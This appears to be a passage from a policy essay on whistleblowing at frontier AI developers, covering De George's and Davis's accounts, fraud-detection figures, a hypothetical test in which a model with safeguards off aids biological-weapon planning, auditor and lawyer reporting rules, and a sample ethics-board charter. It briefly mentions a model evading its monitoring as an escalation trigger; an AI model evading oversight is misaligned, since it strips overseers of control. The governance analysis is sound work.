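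A regulator is a more neutral judge but may lack the skill to assess a model. Ganz and Koch argue that AI develops so fast that employees can detect risks much better than a regulator could. A regulator may also be unwilling to act. According to Novakovic (2023) in *Corporate whistleblowing*, Jeff Morris spent five years trying to get Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the regulator to deal with financial planners who gave vulnerable customers harmful advice. After he went to the media in 2013, the bank dismissed planners involved, and the story helped bring about a national inquiry into the industry. Morris lost his job, and his family left him under the financial stress.

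Even a skilled and willing regulator may lack the power to act. According to Wiblin, who campaigns for more public pressure on AI companies, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to halt a model's training. The Secretary would have to show an imminent risk and explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe. Any order would expire after 45 days. Wiblin thought it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would meet the bill's standard of "present or impending" risk. After public criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, but Wiblin doubted that the changes would let states halt a dangerous model.

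Publicity can bring in people with more skill or power than the regulator's officials, such as independent scientists or a legislative committee. It doesn't make the officials themselves more skilled, and most members of the public know less about AI than they do.

The public also has a claim to know because it bears the risk. A patient agrees to an operation after hearing what could go wrong, but nobody asks the residents of a city whether they accept a higher chance of a cyberattack on their water supply. One resident can do little about such a risk, and hearing about it may only frighten her, but residents can together press lawmakers to intervene. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) argues that disclosing state secrets can be justified when the whistleblower acts within suitable limits and reveals something the public ought to know and discuss. By that standard,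 people ought to know that a company has accepted a serious risk on their behalf, but they don't need instructions for causing the harm.

Finally, executives can ignore a private warning without facing consequences. The two OpenAI employees who complained about weak monitoring did so in writing, and the executives who rejected their warning do not appear to have faced any consequences until the press reported the emails. *Don't Blow the Whistle!* goes further and argues that openly reporting wrongdoing to people in authority is usually disastrous for both the whistleblower and her cause. That seems too pessimistic, because outsiders rarely hear about the private warnings that work.

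### Preventing harm or avoiding complicity

Many philosophers assume that an employee owes her employer some loyalty, so whistleblowing needs a justification. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, think that an employee only trades her work for pay, and that this exchange doesn't create a duty of loyalty. Even then, if she promised confidentiality, she would still have to consider that promise.

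Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, based his account on preventing harm. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes his rule of thumb for engineers who know that a product is unsafe. An engineer may go public if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm,
2. he has told his superiors about his concerns, and
3. he has exhausted the company's internal channels, including the board of directors, without getting a satisfactory response.

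He has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. he has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that he is right, and
5. he has strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

De George sets a high standard for when whistleblowing is a duty because whistleblowers often suffer. Tyler Shultz reported his employer, the blood-testing company Theranos, to a state regulator in 2015, and the dispute with its lawyers cost him and his family hundreds of thousands of dollars. De George would not require anyone to make that sacrifice for a disclosure that was likely to fail.

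Requiring people to try every internal channel first makes sense if the company can correct itself. Some philosophers see whistleblowing as one of the normal ways an organisation fixes its mistakes. Jing objects in *Speaking Truth to Power* that this view assumes organisations are already open and work well. An engineer at a secretive company could try every internal channel without getting the risk addressed, while alerting her managers that she might disclose it.

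Michael Davis, another American philosopher, thought De George's account fitted real whistleblowers badly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, gave evidence to a presidential commission after the seven astronauts had died, when it was too late to save them. De George's defenders can reply that his evidence might have prevented the next accident, but Davis's explanation was that Boisjoly would have been helping to hide the truth if he had kept quiet.

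Davis argues that an employee must blow the whistle if she believes her company is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. Both beliefs must be justified and true. She doesn't have to show that speaking up will succeed, because the purpose of blowing the whistle is to stop taking part in the wrong. She can tell the public or someone who properly represents it, so a report to a competent regulator could be enough.

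### A danger that is uncertain but very large

Suppose an engineer has good evidence that releasing a model creates a 1% chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, but by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies.

De George's wording does not fit this danger well. He wrote about "the harm that will be done by the product", and this model will probably do no harm. Novakovic's fuller version of De George's fourth condition asks for evidence of a "serious and likely danger", and a 1% chance is not likely. Still, it would be odd to let an engineer warn the public about a faulty car that will certainly kill two people but not about this model. If we count the size of the danger as well as its probability, she may go public once she has tried the internal channels. She would rarely have a duty to do so, because she would need strong evidence that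 publicity will prevent an attack, and the attack is unlikely to happen even if she stays silent.

Davis's account depends much more on how the company behaves. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done something wrong, and so has a company that hides a 1% chance of mass death from the people at risk. If the engineer helped build the model, Davis's account requires her to speak, even if she expects to fail. But suppose the executives read her evidence, consult outside experts and honestly conclude that the real probability is one in a million. They may be mistaken without doing anything seriously wrong. She would then have no duty to speak on Davis's account, though De George might still permit her to.

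The two philosophers also disagree about who should speak. If an engineer who works on an unrelated product sees the test results, De George's conditions apply to her as much as to anyone else, but Davis's don't, because her own work contributes nothing to the danger. Davis's account also covers only current insiders, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes would exclude some famous whistleblowers, including Edward Snowden. It would also exclude a researcher who resigned before speaking, even though she may know as much as she did before she left.

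De George is more helpful to someone choosing between a regulator and a newspaper, because he asks what the disclosure will achieve. His advice needs a deadline for internal reporting, because an engineer who works through every internal channel could reach the directors only after the release.

### How much do insiders detect?

The best figures on detection come from fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys fraud investigators about cases they have handled. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, and reviews by managers 13%. Tips have been the most common way frauds were detected in every edition since 1996.

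Employees provided 55% of the tips, so they detected roughly 24% of the frauds. Another 14% of tips were anonymous. If employees sent all of those too, their share of the frauds would be about 30%. Ganz and Koch, using older figures, credit whistleblower protections with exposing 40% of fraud in other industries, but that figure includes tips from customers and suppliers, who don't risk losing a job.

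Organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 and took 11 months to detect the fraud, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The channels may explain part of the difference, but organisations that set them up probably take other precautions against fraud too.

These figures leave out undetected fraud, so the survey can't show whether employees notice petty theft but miss clever accounting tricks. It also doesn't count mistaken tips, so we can't use it to estimate how often employees' tips are right.

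There are stronger reasons not to apply the figures to AI models. The survey covers people who misuse their employer's money or property, and most employers want to know if someone is stealing from them. But an engineer who reports a dangerous model may be asking her employer to give up a profitable launch. Investigators can also check a forged invoice against bank records, while experts may disagree for months about how to interpret a model's test results. Customers provided 21% of the fraud tips and suppliers 11%, but an unreleased model has no customers who could notice a problem.

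Speed also matters more for AI models than for fraud. Frauds detected through tips had typically lasted 12 months. A company can recover from losing $100,000 to a dishonest manager in that time, but it can't recall a model after publishing its weights.

The survey suggests that insiders notice things that formal checks miss, even in organisations with auditors. It doesn't measure what share of dangerous models insiders would catch, and nobody has a comparable count of AI risks.

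### A test suggests a model could help make a biological weapon

Suppose a company asks 60 people without laboratory training to write a plan for making a biological weapon. Half use an ordinary search engine. The other half can also use the company's unreleased model, with its safeguards switched off. Experts judge 2 of the first group's 30 plans workable, and 9 of the second group's 30.

If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 4% of the time, so the result is worth taking seriously but far from conclusive. A workable plan is also much easier to produce than a weapon, and the safeguards might stop customers from getting the same help. The company intends to release the model on 1 October. On 7 September the scientist who ran the test tells the head of safety and the chair of the directors' safety committee. They call the result preliminary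 and refuse to repeat the test before the launch.

She should go to a regulator next. An official needs enough information to check her claim and act on it in time:

- the exact version of the model, and who can already use it
- how she chose the participants, and how the experts judged the plans
- which safeguards she switched off, and whether anyone has tested the model with them on
- how well the company protects the model from theft
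- the release date, and what the executives decided after reading her results

Her first message should not include the plans or the model's answers. She can say that they exist and ask for a secure way to show them to a specialist. The attorney general's office may not employ such a specialist, but SB 53 also protects safety staff who report to a federal authority, such as the FBI, which has a directorate for weapons of mass destruction.

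The public needs much less. The table shows how she might divide the information if she later decided to speak openly.

| Information | Regulator | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The purpose of the test and its overall result | Yes | Yes |
| The participants' plans and the model's answers | Only specialists, through a secure route | No |
| The questions that got the most useful answers | Only specialists, through a secure route | No |
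| How to get around the safeguards | Only specialists, through a secure route | No |
| Doubts about the result | Yes | Yes |
| Who knew about it, and what they decided | Yes, with documents | Yes, if she can support it |

A public statement could be as short as this: "In a test, 9 of 30 untrained people using an unreleased model with its safeguards off produced plans for a biological weapon that experts judged workable, compared with 2 of 30 without the model. The test did not show that anyone could carry out such a plan. The company has refused to repeat the test before releasing the model on 1 October." This would explain the dispute to readers while telling a would-be attacker very little.

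That is true only while the company controls the model. Once anyone can use it, attackers can learn from the same statement which model to try. If the company can fix the safeguards within days, she should normally let it do so before she speaks. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often tell the maker privately and set a date for publication, so that the maker has time and a reason to fix it. If the company has already published the model's weights, no fix can reach every copy. She might then do more good by privately warning firms that make DNA to order, which can screen for suspicious requests, than by warning the public.

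Suppose she reports to the attorney general and the FBI on 10 September and explains why they need to act before 1 October. If an official replies that the company has agreed to delay the release while specialists repeat the test, she has no good reason to go public, however slow the process seems. She would have a much better reason if she had heard nothing by 24 September, or if both offices said they had no power to intervene. Her reason would be stronger still if the company told the public that its tests had found no sign of the danger.

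She should base her deadline on the release date and leave enough time for a warning to have some effect. European law normally gives an authority three months to answer, which would be too long here. California law would not clearly protect her if she gave the figures to a reporter. De George would permit her to go public if she had also taken the matter to the full board, but he would not require it unless she had strong evidence that publicity would stop the release. Davis would require her to go public if the company was knowingly hiding a serious risk and her silence would help it do so.

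An official might also investigate and disagree with her. If specialists repeated the test with 600 people and found no difference between the groups, she should accept that her result was probably a fluke. If the official instead closed the case after a phone call with the company's lawyers, that would give her no new evidence about the model, and her reasons for going public would be as strong as if the official had never replied.

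## How can a board be set up so that serious warnings get out?

The scientist who tested the model for help with biological weapons had to work out for herself whom to warn and when. The chair of the directors' safety committee had her result but no fixed procedure for dealing with it. A company could write such a procedure into its ethics board's charter before anyone runs a test like this.

In their 2023 paper, Schuett and colleagues list six jobs that an ethics board could do:

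- advise the directors
- oversee the release of models and research
- help to assess risks
- review how the company manages risk in general
- interpret the company's ethical principles
- serve as a contact point for whistleblowers

A board's job affects what it hears. A board that interprets principles may never see a test result, while one that oversees releases sees results late, when a delay is most expensive. A board that acts as a contact point hears from staff directly. It can take a case to the directors' risk committee, or advise an engineer on finding a lawyer or reporting the matter outside the company.

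Schuett and colleagues think the contact-point role is promising but "could easily make things worse". Staff have to know about and trust the board's commitment to whistleblowers, and at least one board member needs relevant experience. Without that experience, a well-meaning member could expose an engineer by asking her manager a question that only she could have prompted.

### How the design affects what a board hears

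A staff committee hears more than an outside board, but only an outside board can easily bind the company by contract. To help a board learn more, Schuett and colleagues suggest that some members sit in on research projects or directors' meetings.

A board also needs to be able to meet quickly. Axon's old board had only two official meetings a year, though its members kept in touch between them. Meta's Oversight Board must give eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person but only two days' notice of a remote one, or less in an emergency. A board that could meet only on eight weeks' notice would learn about many releases only after they were public.

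Voting rules can also block a warning. If a board of ten needs a two-thirds majority to contact a regulator, four members can keep the matter inside the company. It makes sense to let one member report confidentially to the regulator but to require a majority for a public statement.

A board that has to ask executives for every payment can't easily hire an expert to check a test those executives have dismissed. Meta dealt with this by giving its board's trust several years of funding in advance.

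### The auditors' procedure

Accountants have had a procedure for unwelcome discoveries since the 1990s. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act applies to the outside auditors of companies that file accounts with the SEC. The U.S. Code's *Audit requirements* set out these steps:

1. An auditor who finds signs of an illegal act works out whether one is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts.
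2. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the auditor tells management as soon as practicable and makes sure that the directors' audit committee knows.
3. The auditor reports directly to the full board if the act materially affects the accounts, nobody has taken timely action, and the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard opinion as a result.
4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
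5. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't remove this duty, as the SEC (1997) explained when it adopted its rules for these reports.

If the auditor's report reaches the board on a Monday, the SEC should therefore have it by Wednesday. The auditor doesn't have to weigh loyalty against reporting, because the missing copy triggers the duty to report. The deadlines for the earlier steps are much looser, since "timely" action could take weeks.

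Auditors seldom reported companies to the SEC. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2000), a review by the office that audits government spending for Congress, counted six reports in almost four years. An update, GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), put the total at 29 by May 2003, or about four a year. By comparison, the SEC handled roughly 138 enforcement cases involving accounting or auditing in one year. Of the 29 companies, eight had faced SEC action and ten were still under investigation. The SEC closed the other 11 cases without formal action, sometimes because the company had fixed the problem.

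The accountants' professional body said reports were rare because directors usually act once an auditor warns them. SEC officials agreed this was one reason but thought some auditors were also deciding they didn't have to report. John Dingell, the congressman who had requested the review, called the numbers "abysmal" in a letter published by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats.

A low count fits both explanations. If the threat of a report makes directors fix problems, there should be few reports. But by May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, about one for every four reports it received. It could act only on the failures it discovered. The procedure probably worked some of the time, and some auditors avoided using it.

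### The lawyers' procedure

After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress used section 307 of Sarbanes-Oxley to make the SEC write rules of conduct for companies' securities lawyers. Under the SEC's *SOX 17 C.F.R. 205 Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2020), a lawyer who finds credible evidence of a serious violation must tell the chief legal officer "forthwith". That officer must look into it and reply. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a "reasonable time", she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. She can go straight to the directors if she reasonably believes telling the executives would be futile.

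If the directors don't respond properly either, the lawyer has to explain to them why she is dissatisfied, but she doesn't have to tell the SEC. She may do so in some cases, such as to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial injury. The SEC considered a stronger "noisy withdrawal" rule, under which a lawyer would resign and notify the agency, but left it out of the final rules in *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys*.

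Companies can also create a legal compliance committee of independent directors to receive lawyers' reports. The committee can notify the SEC, by majority vote, if the company ignores its recommendations. The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) estimates that 346 of 11,484 companies and funds, or 3%, have or will have such a committee, and it describes the cases that could lead to a report as "rare".

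Nobody knows how often lawyers report wrongdoing to their own directors, because the reports stay inside the company. The SEC assumes that good lawyers do it routinely, but it has put little pressure on the others. In *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI’s Corporate Governance* (2022), Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, said that in almost 20 years the agency had never brought a case finding a violation of the rule that requires these reports. *SEC Brings First “Up-The-Ladder” Case* (2004) describes a settlement with a general counsel who had reported wrongdoing inside his company, but later than the SEC's staff thought he should have. That case doesn't contradict Lee, because his conduct came before the rule existed.

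An ethics board can borrow from the reporting procedures of both auditors and lawyers. The auditors' procedure has short deadlines and gets a warning to a regulator even if the directors do nothing. The lawyers' procedure lets people skip a useless step, and it allows a lawyer to tell the directors if she thinks the company dismissed her for reporting.

### A sample charter

Suppose a large frontier developer in California sets up an ethics board with seven outside members. The board is a separate nonprofit, and a contract binds the company to the board's charter. Its budget of $2 million a year covers the members, two technical staff and legal advice. The company pays three years in advance. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the budget is 0.4% of revenue.

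#### Access to staff and documents

> 1. Any member may speak privately with any employee or contractor, and may read any safety test record within two business days of asking. The company gives the board a list of planned tests before it runs them. The company may not punish anyone for talking to a member.

A clause requiring the company to give the board a list of planned tests would help members notice when executives leave a bad result out of the board's papers. For example, members would notice if the company ran 40 trials of a model's monitoring and never mentioned the outcome.

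The clause takes up staff time and adds nine people who could leak information. Members and the board's technical staff would have to sign confidentiality agreements, with exceptions for the disclosures this charter allows. A company could get around the clause by discussing bad results only by phone, or by sending members 10,000 pages the night before a meeting. It could also have its lawyers commission the tests and then claim privilege over the results.

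The ban on punishment is necessary because private conversations don't stay private for long. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57% to 67% of whistleblowers in its cases, across various industries, had suffered retaliation, and only 13% had sought anonymity. The true share seeking anonymity is probably higher, since whistleblowers who stay anonymous are harder to study, but hiding names would not have helped most people in these cases.

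#### Protection from removal

> 2. Members serve one three-year term. The company may not remove them. Five of the other six members may remove a colleague for breaking this charter, but never for an opinion, a vote or a report to a regulator. The company may close the board only with 12 months' notice.

This clause is meant to prevent a repeat of Google's advisory council, which never met. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require both a special majority and a special reason. The clause adds a single three-year term to their recommendation, so that members don't keep quiet in the hope of reappointment. The drawbacks are that members leave just as they have become useful, and that the company could be stuck with a lazy member for the full term.

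A company could defeat this clause from the start by choosing agreeable members, so an independent committee should appoint them. The company could still close the board and accept the legal consequences. Schuett and colleagues point out that breaking such a contract exposes the company only to a claim for money, and losing $6 million would matter little to a rich developer. A special share like the one Anthropic's trust holds would be harder to ignore, because it gives its owner rights under company law.

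#### Independent counsel

> 3. The board chooses its own lawyer and decides how much advice it needs, and the company pays. Any employee who brings the board a concern may have ten hours with a different lawyer at the company's expense.

An ethics board can have its own lawyers, independent of the company's, much as the audit committees of listed companies already do. A company's lawyers work every day with the executives who hired them, and Lee said she had several times seen lawyers give advice she considered reckless, which then protected executives from charges. An employee who raises a warning needs a separate lawyer from the board's, because her interests and the board's may conflict.

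At $600 an hour, helping 20 employees a year would cost $120,000. A bigger drawback is that some disputes a conversation could have settled will turn into legal ones. A company that wanted to obstruct the board's lawyer would claim that the important documents were privileged. Sometimes its objection would be legitimate, because showing legal advice to outsiders can destroy the privilege. The board should therefore insist on seeing the facts, but not the company's legal advice.

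#### A right to contact regulators

> 4. Any member may report a danger to the public, in confidence, to a government agency that deals with such dangers, whether or not the company has broken a law. The company gives up any right to sue a member for making such a report.

This clause covers dangers that break no law, which federal trade secret immunity does not cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gave the example of a company releasing a model without following its own safety protocol. However, SB 53 has since made that illegal for large developers.

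A contract can't give an adviser a whistleblower's legal protection, but the company can use it to waive its own claims against her. It can't waive the rights of customers or business partners whose secrets appear in the files she discloses. The company also risks having one mistaken board member send valuable secrets to an agency with poor security. The company could weaken the waiver just by adding that members must "consult" the chief executive first, which would give it time to release the model before a warning got out.

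#### A trigger for compulsory escalation

> 5. The procedure below starts if a test result crosses a danger threshold in the company's safety framework, if the company breaks that framework, if a model evades its monitoring, or if any two members ask for it. The company may not release the model until the procedure ends.

The dates in the table show the slowest case for a problem that the company finds on Monday 3 May 2027.

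| Step | Business days allowed | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The head of safety sends the result to the ethics board and every director | 2 | Wednesday 5 May |
| Executives state in writing what they will do | 5 | Wednesday 12 May |
| The ethics board votes on whether that is enough | 2 | Friday 14 May |
| If it isn't, the directors decide what else to do | 3 | Wednesday 19 May |
| If a majority of the ethics board is still dissatisfied, the company notifies California's attorney general and sends the board a copy | 1 | Thursday 20 May |
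| If no copy arrives, the ethics board sends its own report | 1 | Friday 21 May |

The executives who rejected two employees' warnings about monitoring at OpenAI could continue the tests. Under this clause they would have to defend that decision in writing, and every director would see the evidence within two days, whereas under SB 53 directors can wait almost three months. The trigger also covers tests designed to make a model misbehave, which SB 53 excludes from its incident reports. It includes them because executives and directors get a chance to explain the result before it goes to the state.

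Delaying a model that would earn $10 million a day by 18 days postpones $180 million in revenue, and many of the alarms will be false. That gives executives a strong reason to set the framework's thresholds too high, or to call an awkward result "inconclusive" so that the procedure never starts. Some auditors seem to have avoided their own reporting duty in a similar way. Letting any two board members start the procedure makes it harder to avoid, though those members could also abuse that power to hold up a model they dislike.

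#### Publication after a security review

> 6. The board may publish its conclusions by majority vote. The company has ten business days to request cuts that protect trade secrets or security, and silence counts as consent. A reviewer whom both sides accepted in advance settles any dispute within five business days. The board may tell readers where it made cuts and whether those cuts weaken its case.

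A board with this clause would have an agreed way to explain itself, which OpenAI's directors lacked when they removed Sam Altman in 2023. Publication would sometimes embarrass the company over a problem that turned out to be harmless, and even a careful review could miss a detail that helps an attacker.

A determined company would object to every paragraph on security grounds, so the reviewer should be able to reject such objections as a group. The reviewer also shouldn't do other business with the company. The review can take three weeks, which is too slow when a release is days away, so in an emergency the board should go to a regulator first.

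#### Rules for staff who work with outside safety groups

> 7. The company keeps a written list of the outside safety groups that staff may talk to, the subjects they may discuss and the messaging apps they may use. A named person answers questions about the list within two business days. The company may not punish anyone for conduct the list allowed at the time. Before dismissing someone for breaking these rules, the company shows the ethics board its evidence.

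The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 asked for clear rules like these. A list of such rules would have settled in advance whether staff could set their messages to disappear, though it would not have shown what the deleted messages contained.

Staff would lose some useful informal conversations, because nobody can list every subject. The company also couldn't dismiss a suspected leaker on the spot, though it could suspend her access on full pay while the board read the evidence. The company could most easily evade the clause by dismissing her for something else, such as poor performance. The charter could therefore borrow from the lawyers' rules and let any dismissed safety researcher tell the ethics board that she believes she lost her job for raising a concern.

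### Would executives tell such a board less?

Executives who know that a board can go to the attorney general have a reason to withhold information from it. Even a board with all seven powers might receive polite presentations but little other information.

A stronger board can hear somewhat fewer warnings and still get more of them acted on. Suppose a purely advisory board hears 90 of every 100 serious warnings and persuades the company to act on a fifth of them, or 18. A stronger board that gets action on half the warnings it hears would do better if it heard more than 36. The real break-even point is probably higher, because executives would hide the warnings most likely to stop a launch rather than a random selection.

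Auditors face the same problem, but companies still show them their records because they need a signed audit. An ethics board likewise needs an approval it can withhold. The charter could forbid a release until the board confirms that it has received a result for every test on the list, and could require a named executive to sign a statement that the results are complete. To hide a result, the company would then have to delay the launch or have the executive sign a false statement, which could later help a regulator prove bad faith.

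The charter should also keep most of what the board hears confidential. Executives could discuss half-finished results and doubtful ideas with members without expecting the details to become public, since only formal conclusions and warnings of serious danger would leave the company. Members could also talk to the engineers who ran the tests, so the board wouldn't depend on executives alone for information.

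None of this helps if the company decides not to run a test. A developer that feared its board could stop testing for monitoring failures and still deliver every result on the list on time. Board members might notice if they compared the list with the previous model's list and asked why it was shorter.
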